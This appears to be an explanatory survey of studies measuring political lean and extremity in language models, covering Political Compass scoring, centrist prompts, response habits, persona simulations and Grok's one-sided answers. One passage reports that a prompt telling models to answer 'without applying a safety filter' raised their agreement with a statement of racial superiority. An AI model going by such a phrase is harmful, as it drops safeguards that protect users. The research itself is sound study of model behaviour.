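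Strong answers with no overall direction can also come from a model that does respond to the statements. When a prompt told Gemma 3 27B to answer as someone on the authoritarian left, 87 per cent of its social answers were strong, but its directional agreement on that axis was only 0.53. The strong answers were about as often libertarian as authoritarian, so they largely cancelled out. Both figures resemble Gemma 3 1B's, but 89 per cent of the larger model's economic answers in the same role pointed left, so it was evidently responding to the content.

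Some written answers suggest how this happened. In a version of the test that let models explain their answers, Gemma 3 27B, in the same role, rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The quiz scores that rejection as libertarian. The model also rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The other seven models all scored at or below 0.50 on the social axis in this role, though the 1B model, at exactly 0.50, was uninformative. Debevc and colleagues found almost no refusals but could not tell whether the cause was training data, safety training or the design of the quiz.

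This case comes closest to combining strong positions with a score near the middle, but it occurred only when the model was assigned a role. The score is also an average of 900 runs, which may have leaned in opposite directions.

### Telling a model to be a centrist

The centrist instruction made the answers milder in every model but changed their direction very little. In Gemma 3 27B, economic extremeness fell from 0.61 to 0.21, while directional agreement fell from 0.71 to 0.64, a change of about one statement in 18. Across the seven models above 1B, extremeness on economic statements fell on average from 0.61 to 0.40, and directional agreement fell only from 0.62 to 0.60.

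Directional agreement should be compared with 0.50, not zero. On that basis, Gemma 3 27B lost about a third of its economic lean. It lost none of its lean on social statements, where its directional agreement rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71, even though its extremeness fell from 0.57 to 0.26.

Milder answers can make an average look more centrist even if the model never changes sides. Suppose the answers again count as −2, −1, +1 and +2, and strong answers are equally common on both sides. The distance of the average from zero is then:

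(2 × directional agreement − 1) × (1 + extremeness)

For Gemma 3 27B's social answers, this gives 0.40 × 1.57 = 0.63 with no role and 0.42 × 1.26 = 0.53 with the centrist role. The centrist role moves the average towards the centre even though slightly more of the answers are libertarian. The quiz's real weights differ from this simple scale, but any scoring rule that gives strong answers more weight can produce the same effect.

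An instruction to be moderate may therefore mainly change how strongly a model agrees or disagrees. A developer who checked only whether the score had moved towards the middle could conclude that the instruction had worked, even though the model still took the same side on almost every statement.

The quiz has no neutral option, however, so a model has to choose a side on every statement, and the most moderate response available is to agree or disagree mildly. A real centrist might also reject many of the statements that the models reject. So although the instruction changed the strength of the answers much more than their direction, the results don't show that the models failed to act as centrists.

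### Habits that look like opinions

Response style is an alternative explanation for both strong and mild answers. It includes acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for this effect in human surveys.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current models still have strong built-in biases towards one answer to yes/no questions. It also cites an earlier test of 37,975 question variations in which models leaned towards "No" in English, whereas people tend to lean towards "Yes".

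Models can also avoid strong answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer a workplace survey as those employees. The employees chose the ends of the scale in 27 per cent of their answers, while the median model did so in 3 per cent. Random guessing would have produced about 37 per cent. The models also chose the midpoint more often than the employees did, in 38 per cent of answers compared with 21 per cent.

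The survey was not about politics, and the models were imitating particular people. Still, a model with this habit would look moderate on any questionnaire with a midpoint, even if nearly all its other answers fell on one side. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found signs that newer models vary their answers less than older ones. They suggest that training may favour moderate answers but did not test this.

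The two studies do not contradict each other. The workplace survey had five or seven options, including a midpoint, whereas the Political Compass has four options and no midpoint, so half of its options count as strong. An extremeness of 0.61 is only a little above what random answers would produce, and the same model might rarely choose the ends of a longer scale.

Comparing roles gives some idea of whether a model has a fixed answering habit. The extremeness of Gemma 3 1B stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 in all six conditions on both axes, which strongly suggests such a habit. For Gemma 3 27B it ranged from 0.21 as an economic centrist to 0.94 as an economic authoritarian leftist, so no single habit can explain its answers. Each role could still have its own answering style. The word "centrist" may lead a model to avoid "strongly" whatever the statement says, and a radical role may have the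 opposite effect. The centrist instruction lowered extremeness on both axes, which is consistent with this explanation but also with answers chosen to reflect moderate positions.

One prompt variation showed how a tendency to agree can resemble a radical position. It told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the test with written answers and no assigned role, this raised average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 3, by 1.32 steps for the statement of racial superiority, 1.22 for the statement that a one-party state has an efficiency advantage, and 1.20 for a statement about astrology. Debevc and colleagues picked these three statements because agreement with them had changed the most, so the figures are not typical. But the similar increase for astrology suggests that the instruction made the models more agreeable in general, rather than more politically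 extreme.

Training on text with no political content can change a model's scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. Both kinds shifted the scores. In a model made by Mistral, all four neutral sets significantly changed the scores on both axes. Neutral text gives no obvious reason to become more left-wing or more authoritarian. The training may have altered how the models handle multiple-choice questions, although Kamal and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

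Opposite wordings of the same statement test these habits better than reordering the options does. Someone who agrees that taxes on the rich are too high should disagree that they are too low. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey included 13 reverse-worded items, such as "I usually resist new ideas". On a five-point scale, where 5 meant the strongest agreement, the employees surveyed averaged 1.86 on this item. Microsoft-Decision-1, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, averaged 3.86, and it answered most of the reverse-worded items as if they were worded positively.

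### Forced choices and free answers

In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the four options, without letting it write anything. People rarely use chatbots this way. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued that forced choices are a poor guide to what a model writes when it can answer freely.

Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies with the Political Compass had used prompts that pushed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, the ten models they tested often failed to give a valid answer. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT models never gave one, and even the most compliant model failed about a quarter of the time. They read 100 of the invalid answers and found that the model argued for both sides in 63 and refused to respond in only six. The quiz has no option for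 weighing both sides, although such an answer might be the most moderate one.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to state its opinion. These positions are about three points apart, a larger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz website's own chart for 2020.

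The most serious problem was that some answers reversed when Röttger and colleagues asked for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in the multiple-choice version but usually disagreed in the texts it wrote. A small model from Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from usually disagreeing to usually agreeing on any statement.

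Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so response style may explain part of the change. The models may have agreed too readily when choosing an option, disagreed too readily when writing, or both. In a sample of 200 written answers, 79 per cent expressed disagreement with the statement. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but answering habits can still affect it.

These results describe models released in 2023. Debevc and colleagues' 2026 study updates them with a second experiment in English. Each model wrote a response to the statement and then chose which of the four options best matched what it had written. Where both the text and the choice were clear, they agreed in 95 per cent of cases. Agreement was lower for the two smallest Gemma models, at 75 per cent for 1B and 88 per cent for 4B.

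In ordinary chat, the models came out 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than in the direct multiple-choice test, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no difference. The Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the gap was larger when they did, at 1.91 points on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. The direct test would have made these models look more centrist than their answers after reasoning did.

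Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two experiments, so these gaps are rough estimates. In a much larger comparison within the Qwen family, reasoning moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left. It also made the results less sensitive to the prompt, with positions spread over about half the area they covered without reasoning. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

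The newer results weaken the objection for the larger models but don't resolve it. Röttger and colleagues counted reversals statement by statement, whereas the 2026 comparison looks mainly at overall positions. It shows that the average changed only modestly in ordinary chat, but the models could still have switched sides on many statements if the changes cancelled out.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the quiz because collecting its millions of responses as free text would be too expensive. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on many different political tests. This is a reasonable defence of using the quiz to measure direction, but it gives little support for using it to measure extremity, since several tests can place a model on the left but differ on how far left it is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) keeps a five-point scale for comparisons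 but adds open-text answers, partly because models may tend to agree with statements on such scales.

### No population's centre

Even if the scores were perfectly reliable, it would be unclear what distance from the origin means. The creators of The Political Compass say on their website that the test profiles political personalities "applicable to all democracies", but they do not name a population whose average or median defines the centre in their description of the test there.

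Under the scoring rule, the origin is the average position of respondents who answer at random, and it isn't based on how voters answer. If most people in a country reject the statement of racial superiority, for example, the median answer there is libertarian. With enough statements of this kind, someone who gave the median answer to every statement would land well on the libertarian side of the origin.

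Directional agreement also does not show how a model compares with the public. With no role, 65 per cent of the social answers from Gemma 3 12B were libertarian. If a country's median citizen gave libertarian answers to 65 per cent of the same statements, the model might match that citizen exactly. If the median citizen gave them to 45 per cent, the model would be clearly more libertarian than the public.

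The centre also differs between countries and changes over time. Debevc and colleagues note that the quiz has been online since 2001 and that, as far as they know, its statements and scoring have changed little. A statement that divided voters then may have wide support now, and the quiz leaves out newer disputes. Translating it into 14 languages does not solve this because a French or Persian version still measures distance from the same origin. The political roles kept roughly the same arrangement in every language, which suggests that the models were not adopting the politics of different countries.

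The result of the centrist instruction is harder to interpret because the test's origin may not mark the political centre. When told to answer as centrists, the models landed close to where they had with no role, which for the larger models was the libertarian left. The models may have a left-leaning idea of what a centrist thinks. Ordinary centrists might also land in that area, if the origin is further right or more authoritarian than they are.

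Researchers could decide between these explanations by giving the 62 statements to a representative sample of a named population and recording the median answer to each. They could then measure a model's distance from that median, as Aldahoul and colleagues' data allow for American voters. The sample would also show how often self-described centrists choose "agree" over "strongly agree", and whether they agree or disagree with each statement.

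## Spread across repeated answers and simulated people

Variance and its square root, the standard deviation, can measure how much a model's answers differ across issues, across varied prompts like those Debevc and colleagues used, or across the roles the model plays, so two models with the same variance may have little in common.

### Three kinds of variance

Suppose a model gives the answers −2 and +2 on a scale from −3 to +3. The mean is 0 and the variance is 4, whatever the reason for the difference:

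| What changed between the answers | Example | What the variance shows |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | −2 on health care, +2 on policing | Strong positions that cancel |
| The repetition or the wording | −2 on health care, then +2 on health care | No steady position on health care |
| The persona | −2 as a union organiser, +2 as a banker | An ability to play different roles |

Only variance across issues bears directly on whether strong positions cancel out, and Aldahoul and colleagues' study reports this kind of variance for survey answers. If a researcher pools repeated answers on several issues, the total variance is the variance of the issue averages plus the average variance within each issue. A total variance of 4 could therefore come entirely from opposite positions on different issues or entirely from inconsistent answers on each issue.

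Several studies measure only how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which scores models in role-played political scenarios, computes the variance of a model's scores across rewordings of the same scenario. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) counts how often a model switches between supporting and opposing a motion when the prompt changes. Smaller models switched occasionally and larger ones rarely, and the models' overall political patterns stayed the same. A low switching rate makes the measured position on each motion more reliable, but that position could be mild or radical.

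A measure of how much a model's answers vary can accidentally reflect their political lean as well. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) puts each question to a model in 50 wordings and reports the standard deviation of the model's bias. The printed formula squares each bias without first subtracting the average, so a model with a bias of exactly 0.3 in every wording would get a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.

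### One number for lean and steadiness

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, combined the two quantities deliberately. They put questions about the presidential race, immigration, abortion and the parties' competence to 43 models, ten times each, and classified every answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. Their score has three steps:

direction = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

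entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

score = direction × (1 − entropy / log₂(3))

Here p is the share of answers in each category. Entropy is 0 if all the answers fall in one category and log₂(3), about 1.58, if they are split equally among the three. The paper omits the minus sign from the entropy formula, but the range it gives is only possible with one. The presidential race has no neutral option, so its maximum entropy is 1.

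A score of +1 means that every answer was Democratic, and −1 that every answer was Republican. Scattered answers pull the score towards zero. Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid treating a model that wavers between the parties as neutral, but the penalty creates new ties:

| Democratic / neutral / Republican answers | Direction | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
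| 74% / 0% / 26% | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first hypothetical model never gives a Republican answer, and the second gives one about a quarter of the time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero may mean either neutrality or inconsistency. The first two rows show that scores further from zero can be ambiguous too.

The score can also be the same whether a model wavers on each question or takes steady but opposing positions on different questions. Peng and colleagues asked three questions about immigration, covering border agents, the use of the military and legal entry. Suppose one model always gives the Republican answer on the military and the Democratic answer on the other two, while another gives the Democratic answer to each question about two times in three. If the answers are pooled, both models score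 0.14, although only the first has steady positions that partly cancel. Reporting direction and entropy separately for each question would distinguish them.

Peng and colleagues could score 41 of the 43 models, and the scores ranged from −0.39 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.23. They labelled scores between −0.4 and 0 "Center-Right" and scores from 0 to 0.4 "Center-Left". Because the measure penalises mixed answers, a model that gave 83 per cent Republican answers and 17 per cent Democratic ones would score about −0.39 and count as centre-right, even though its answers were heavily one-sided.

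A score at the top of the range does not show extremity either. Claude 3 Sonnet and InternLM 2.5 20B both scored 1.00, but the coding merges "strongly" with "somewhat" and, on abortion, counts "legal in all cases" and "legal in most cases" as the same answer. A model that always chose the milder Democratic option would therefore also score 1.00. The models answered only 66 per cent of the questions on average, and the score does not show how many answers it is based on. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

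### How much of the map personas can reach

A model's answers also vary when researchers assign it different personas. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested seven open models on the Political Compass, with each model playing 200,000 personas. The personas came from a collection of short synthetic descriptions, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the differences between personas.

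Each persona produces a point (x, y) on the compass. The study summarises the resulting cloud in two ways:

average distance = the mean of √((x − cₓ)² + (y − cᵧ)²)

coverage = occupied grid cells / all grid cells

The point (cₓ, cᵧ) is the average of all the personas' coordinates. Like variance, the average distance from this point measures how spread out the personas are, not how far they are from the political centre.

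| Model | Average distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.28 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.52 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.45 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.38 | 46% |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.23 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.57 | 26% |

The larger model covered more of the compass in both families that the study tested at two sizes. The average distance rose with size for Qwen but fell slightly for Llama, so these results only partly support the study's broader conclusion that larger models show greater dispersion.

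The two measures can disagree because coverage counts a cell with one persona as much as a cell with 10,000, so a few unusual personas can produce high coverage. If 990 of 1,000 personas share one point and the other ten lie five units away, evenly spaced around it in ten different cells, the personas occupy 11 cells but have an average distance of 0.05. If the personas instead split equally between two points four units apart, they occupy two cells and have an average distance of 2.

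Wide coverage does not show where a model lands without an assigned role. The researchers measured that default position separately, by running the quiz without a persona. Llama 3.1 70B reached about half of the cells in the authoritarian-right quadrant, although its personas fell mostly on the libertarian left. Those distant cells show which answers it can produce for a suitable character. A model that gave the same radical answers in every role would occupy a single cell.

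The distribution of answers also depends on which personas are included. Personas connected with business gave answers further to the right than the average persona, and those connected with history gave answers further to the left, so a different mix would move the centre. According to the study, its distributions do not estimate the politics of any real population.

Explicit labels moved the models much further. Adding "right leaning authoritarian" to the personas shifted Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 points towards authoritarianism. Adding "left leaning libertarian" moved three of the four small models to the right on economics, possibly because Americans associate the word "libertarian" with free markets. A model that fails to reach part of the compass may therefore have misinterpreted the instruction.

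Rewording the instruction moved the centre of Llama 3.1 70B's cloud of personas by about 0.7 points on average, roughly half the typical distance between a persona and that centre. Reordering the options moved it by less than 0.1 points.

### Matching the median and missing the tails

Personas can also spread out too little. This matters when researchers use a model to stand in for a population, because the simulated people may have the right average and still leave out everyone with strong views. The invented example below places 100 real people and 100 simulated ones on a seven-point scale:

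| Position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 15 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Simulated people | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The real and simulated groups both have a median and a mean of 0, but 30 of the real people hold one of the two outermost positions and none of the simulated people do.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover's distance, compares whole distributions by treating them as two piles of earth and finding the least work needed to reshape one into the other. On the left side, 15 simulated people have to move from −1 to −3, which takes 30 steps. Ten more move from −1 to −2 and ten from 0 to −1, which takes another 20. The right side also takes 50 steps, so the total is 100 steps for 100 people, a distance of 1.

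Moving all the real people one step to the right on a longer scale would also give a distance of 1, but would leave the tails intact. So researchers also need to look at the averages and the spread to see what went wrong.

This kind of comparison suits a simulated population but not a single model answering for itself. A model that took the median position on every issue would be a centrist relative to that population, and nobody would expect one respondent to show the range of views found in a population, including its extremes.

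### Simulated partisans without extreme ratings

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, found that simulations of American partisans lacked the tails of the answer distribution, where the most extreme responses fall. They used a 2022 Pew survey that asked Democrats and Republicans to compare each party's supporters with other Americans. The options ran from "a lot more moral" to "a lot more immoral", with similar scales for honesty, intelligence, diligence and open-mindedness.

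One method they tested, Generative Agent, had GPT-4o write expert-style reflections on a person's life story and then reason about how that person would answer. The simulated people rarely gave the strongest ratings. Simulated partisans still differed by party almost as much as real ones. The gaps in their ratings of the two parties were 1.26 and 1.49 points, compared with 1.63 and 1.61 among real people.

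Simulated members of a party varied only about half as much as real members. The difference shows up in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. Cohen's d was about 2.2 for the real partisans and 3.6 to 3.8 for the simulated ones. Dividing each gap by its d gives a typical spread of 0.71 to 0.74 points among real people and 0.35 to 0.40 points among simulated ones.

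Another comparison, closer to the invented example, concerned the gap between how willing partisans think the other side is to undermine democratic rules and how willing that side says it is. In the Democratic results, checking only the average would have favored the worse simulation. Generative Agent produced an average gap of 0.460, almost the same as the human 0.445, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.202. Kang and colleagues' own method, run on the model Qwen 2 72B, had a less accurate average of 0.381 but a distance of only 0.086.

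Kang and colleagues give the model a long life story in the form of an interview, and a second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones. The stories may not account for the whole improvement, because they used base models, while Generative Agent used GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model. They argue that instruction tuning makes answers more uniform, but this comparison changes both the model and the method.

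The ratings also concern the character of the parties' supporters, so the missing answers reflect strength of partisan feeling more than distance on policy. A simulated Republican who calls Democrats "somewhat more immoral" might still want to abolish income tax. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar reluctance to use the ends of a workplace scale, which suggests a response style that isn't confined to politics.

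Answers to policy questions show a similar lack of spread. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They asked it to answer as a member of a group, such as conservative white women, and repeated each request twenty times. They also asked it to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option.

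The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution than the role-played answers in 77 per cent of cases. On average, their standard deviation was 0.04 too high, while that of the role-played answers was 0.42 too low. GPT-4o-mini could evidently describe disagreement within a group that it did not reproduce when playing the members one at a time, although its training data may have included summaries of the survey.

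The role-play's design explains part of the failure. Every request described the same conservative white woman, so the spread came only from randomness in the model's answers. Gong and colleagues compared that spread with the differences between thousands of real women who fit that description but otherwise have little in common.

### Lasting differences or noise

Adding randomness would bring the role-played answers closer to the real distribution, but it would not create people with different views. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, separate the two with a measure of reliability:

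reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + average variance within a person)

The variance between people measures how much their average answers to a question differ, and the variance within a person measures how much that person's answers differ when asked again. If half of a simulated public always answers −1 and the other half always answers +1, the reliability is 1. If everyone chooses between −1 and +1 by coin toss each time, the reliability is 0, even though a single survey would show roughly the same even split.

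Bang and colleagues used models from three families, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to simulate respondents to three American surveys, describing each person by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in real people's answers, and simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. GPT-6.1 Sol exaggerated the most, with its two parties more than twice as far apart as the real ones and less than half the human spread within each party. However, its answers may have been more consistent because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the open models answered them one at a time.

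These correlations matter because a simulated public can match the real one on every question and still combine the answers wrongly within individuals. Suppose the real public is split evenly between left and right on both taxes and guns, and people's views on the two issues are unrelated. About 50 of every 100 people would then be on the left on one issue and on the right on the other. A simulation in which everyone follows party lines could have the same even split on each issue, and so a Wasserstein distance of zero on both, but it would leave out all the voters whose positions cancel, including anyone like Broockman's uncle.

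The usual remedies are to make the model's choices more random, tell it that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. All three weakened the excess correlations, but mostly by making answers less stable. With the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, these personas were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable as real people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to make them more stable, personas of the same party went back to answering uniformly.

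Their alternative gives each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party. These disagreements are more common among personas with less interest in politics. On the same survey, the method reached 95 per cent of human reliability. Its error in reproducing the correlations was 1.68, compared with 1.10 for a second sample of real people.

The improvement makes for a better simulated public, but it is not evidence that the model itself combines left and right positions, because the researchers wrote the mixture behind the personas' offsetting answers into the prompt. For example, they describe a persona as noticeably more conservative on climate than people who share its general politics.

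## Grok: a small average lean and few neutral answers

Grok is a family of chatbots from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also replies to users on his social network X. Musk has promoted it as "anti-woke", but tests of its political lean have given conflicting results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model among eight. A model that gives one-sided answers in both directions could produce these results, because a slightly different set of questions would move its average to the other side.

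### Promptfoo's test of four models

Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compares Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, with three competitors. Promptfoo makes software for testing language models, so the test also advertises the company's product.

The company wrote a few political statements and used its software to generate 2,500 more like them. It prompted each model to agree or disagree in one clear sentence, without hedging or claiming neutrality. Another language model then scored each reply on a seven-point scale from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing), with 0.5 as the centre.

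The last column below combines each model's lean and spread using the identity from the first section, then takes the square root. This column is not in Promptfoo's article, and the calculation assumes that the spread Promptfoo prints beside each average is a standard deviation.

| Model | Average score | Centre responses | Extreme responses | Typical distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 6.0% | 30.8% | 0.37 |
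| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 5.5% | 57.8% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 2.1% | 67.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 16.1% | 38.7% | 0.34 |

GPT-4.1 leaned furthest left but gave the fewest extreme responses. Grok 4 was closer to the centre on average but gave the most. Its replies fell on both sides of the centre, scoring 0 for supporting lower corporate taxes and 1 for supporting profit-sharing with workers. Grok's overall lean accounts for only about an eighth of its squared distance from the centre, while GPT-4.1's accounts for more than two-fifths.

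The models' typical distances from the centre differ much less than their shares of extreme responses. Grok 4 and Gemini are almost equally far from the centre, and GPT-4.1 is further out than Claude despite having fewer extreme responses. A cut-off for extreme responses exaggerates small differences when many answers fall close to it.

The cut-off for extreme replies is also unclear. Promptfoo says it counted scores of 0.17 or below and 0.83 or above, and calls these the "strongly" left and right categories. But its scale labels 0.83 "left-wing" and 0.17 "right-wing", without "strongly". If every reply received one of the seven listed scores, GPT-4.1's average under the stated rule could be no higher than about 0.72, which is below its reported average. Either the scores often fell between the listed points or only the outermost categories counted as extreme.

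The left, centre and right shares add up to more than 100 per cent for every model, from 101.5 for Grok 4 to 104.8 for GPT-4.1, perhaps because the categories overlap. This hardly matters for Grok, because its left share (67.4 per cent) is so much larger than its right share (32.0 per cent).

Promptfoo names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and GPT-4.1 in another, and its sample code uses GPT-5. It also had all four tested models score all the replies. Grok's average ranged from 0.628 with Claude as the judge to 0.685 with GPT-4.1, and the mean of the four averages is 0.655, the same as the headline figure.

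The four judges' scores correlated at 0.92 or higher, which supports their left-to-right ordering of the replies. It is weaker evidence of how far left or right each reply is, since two judges can agree on the order even if only one uses the ends of the scale. Promptfoo reports that 93.3 per cent of Claude's scores as a judge were "moderate" but does not define the word. If it means "not extreme", Claude found much less extremity than the main table reports.

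Even if a score of 0 or 1 is reliable, the position may not be radical. All four models scored 1 for supporting a national minimum wage of $15, which is well within mainstream American politics. Grok's wording may also have affected its scores. Its replies often began "I strongly agree", and a judge could easily score an emphatic sentence as more extreme than a plain one with the same content.

A habit of agreeing could also produce answers at both ends of the political scale, because the statements include left-wing and right-wing claims. Grok strongly agreed with lower corporate taxes, profit-sharing, free-market capitalism and the $15 minimum wage. But agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, since Grok rejected government ownership of public utilities and the claim that renewable subsidies distort the market.

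Promptfoo concedes that its prompt, which forced models to take a stance, may also partly explain Grok's extreme responses. The prompt used one fixed template throughout. *Templated or fully synthetic?*, a 2026 study of Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini, found that fixed-template prompts tended to draw more polarised answers than prompts written by a language model.

### Replaying real users' questions

Because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick a side in one sentence, Aldahoul and colleagues took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A classifier labelled 1,493 of 42,300 American conversations as political, and the researchers kept the 1,019 with no more than three turns. They then asked five newer models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, the first substantive political question from each conversation.

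Three language models labelled the original answer and the five new ones as liberal, conservative or neutral. These judges were given all six answers side by side, without the names of the models that had written them. Each answer received the majority label. All three judges gave valid labels for 883 conversations. The last column below is the sum of the liberal and conservative shares.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) | Either side |
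|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 | 19.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 | 23.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 | 35.6% |

Grok's net lean is almost the same as that of the original answers, but it took a side in about a third of the conversations, compared with a fifth for the original answers. Most of Grok's one-sided answers cancel each other out in the net figure. Mistral Large 3 took a side slightly more often than Grok, but mainly the liberal one, so its net lean is more than three times as large as Grok's. Aldahoul and colleagues say Grok had the lowest neutral rate of any model, but their own figure for Mistral is lower.

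Grok leaned conservative on surveillance and privacy, by 12.5 points, and on war and the military, by 5.7 points. The lean on war is a difference of only about five conversations out of 90. Grok was about as liberal as the most liberal models on criminal justice and economic systems.

The largest conservative share was on 66 prompts about alternate histories involving the Nazis. The judges labelled 59.4 per cent of Grok's answers to these prompts conservative, which is about 39 answers, or a third of all its conservative ones. Without these prompts, Grok's net liberal lean would be between 9 and 12 points, depending on how many of the remaining answers to them were liberal. A "conservative" label on a story in which Germany wins the war may describe the plot rather than a position on policy.

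The judges agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). If two judges each labelled 75 per cent of answers neutral, 20 per cent liberal and 5 per cent conservative, a kappa of 0.38 would mean they disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Anthropic and Mistral each made both a judge and one of the replayed models, although the study says the judges came from other laboratories. Random errors would add liberal and conservative labels to every model's answers, so they can't easily explain why Grok received twice as many conservative labels as the original answers.

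Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that Grok's moderate net lean hides "strongly opposing positions". The labels record only which side each answer took, so they show that Grok's positions were opposing but not that they were strong. A mix of mildly liberal and mildly conservative answers could have produced the same results.

### Later versions of Grok

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and requested 30-word answers. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the versions tested.

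Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that about 40 per cent of Grok's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, 33 per cent only right-leaning ones and 27 per cent both. GPT-5.5's single right-only answer made up 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 30 questions. Grok therefore gave roughly 12 left-only answers, 10 right-only ones and 8 with both sides.

Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 7 per cent. Its net lean to the left was about two questions, the same as Grok's. Mediaite calls the two models "by far the most balanced", but Grok usually gave only one side, and which side depended on the question. On transgender rights, for instance, it gave only right-leaning arguments.

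A hobbyist who gave chatbots the Political Compass test at least five times each also found Grok near the middle. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reports that two recent versions fell on the line between left and right, and Grok 4.3 fell to the right of it. Grok 4.3 gave one-sided answers to almost three-quarters of the Post's questions.

None of these tests measures how far Grok's positions are from a centre. A Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), comes closer because it scored six models on a graded scale across 107 propositions related to the country's 2026 election. Grok's positions differed most from those of the other models. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92, while the other five models averaged +0.79 and two parties, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats, were at +2.

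Grok often took the same side as the other models, but more strongly. It scored +1.43 on immediate deportation for minor offences, compared with their average of +0.63, and +1.40 on imprisoning children, compared with +0.63. It took the opposite side on introducing a third legal gender, scoring −0.46 compared with +0.83. These propositions are among those that divided the models most, so they are not typical of all 107. Grok's scores show strong positions on particular issues, though a position that two established parties share is hard to call radical in Swedish politics.

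Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, also shows opposite shifts that an average would hide. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's and found that they placed liberals further left and conservatives further right. The study suggests that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters, but the study's classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions in more detail.

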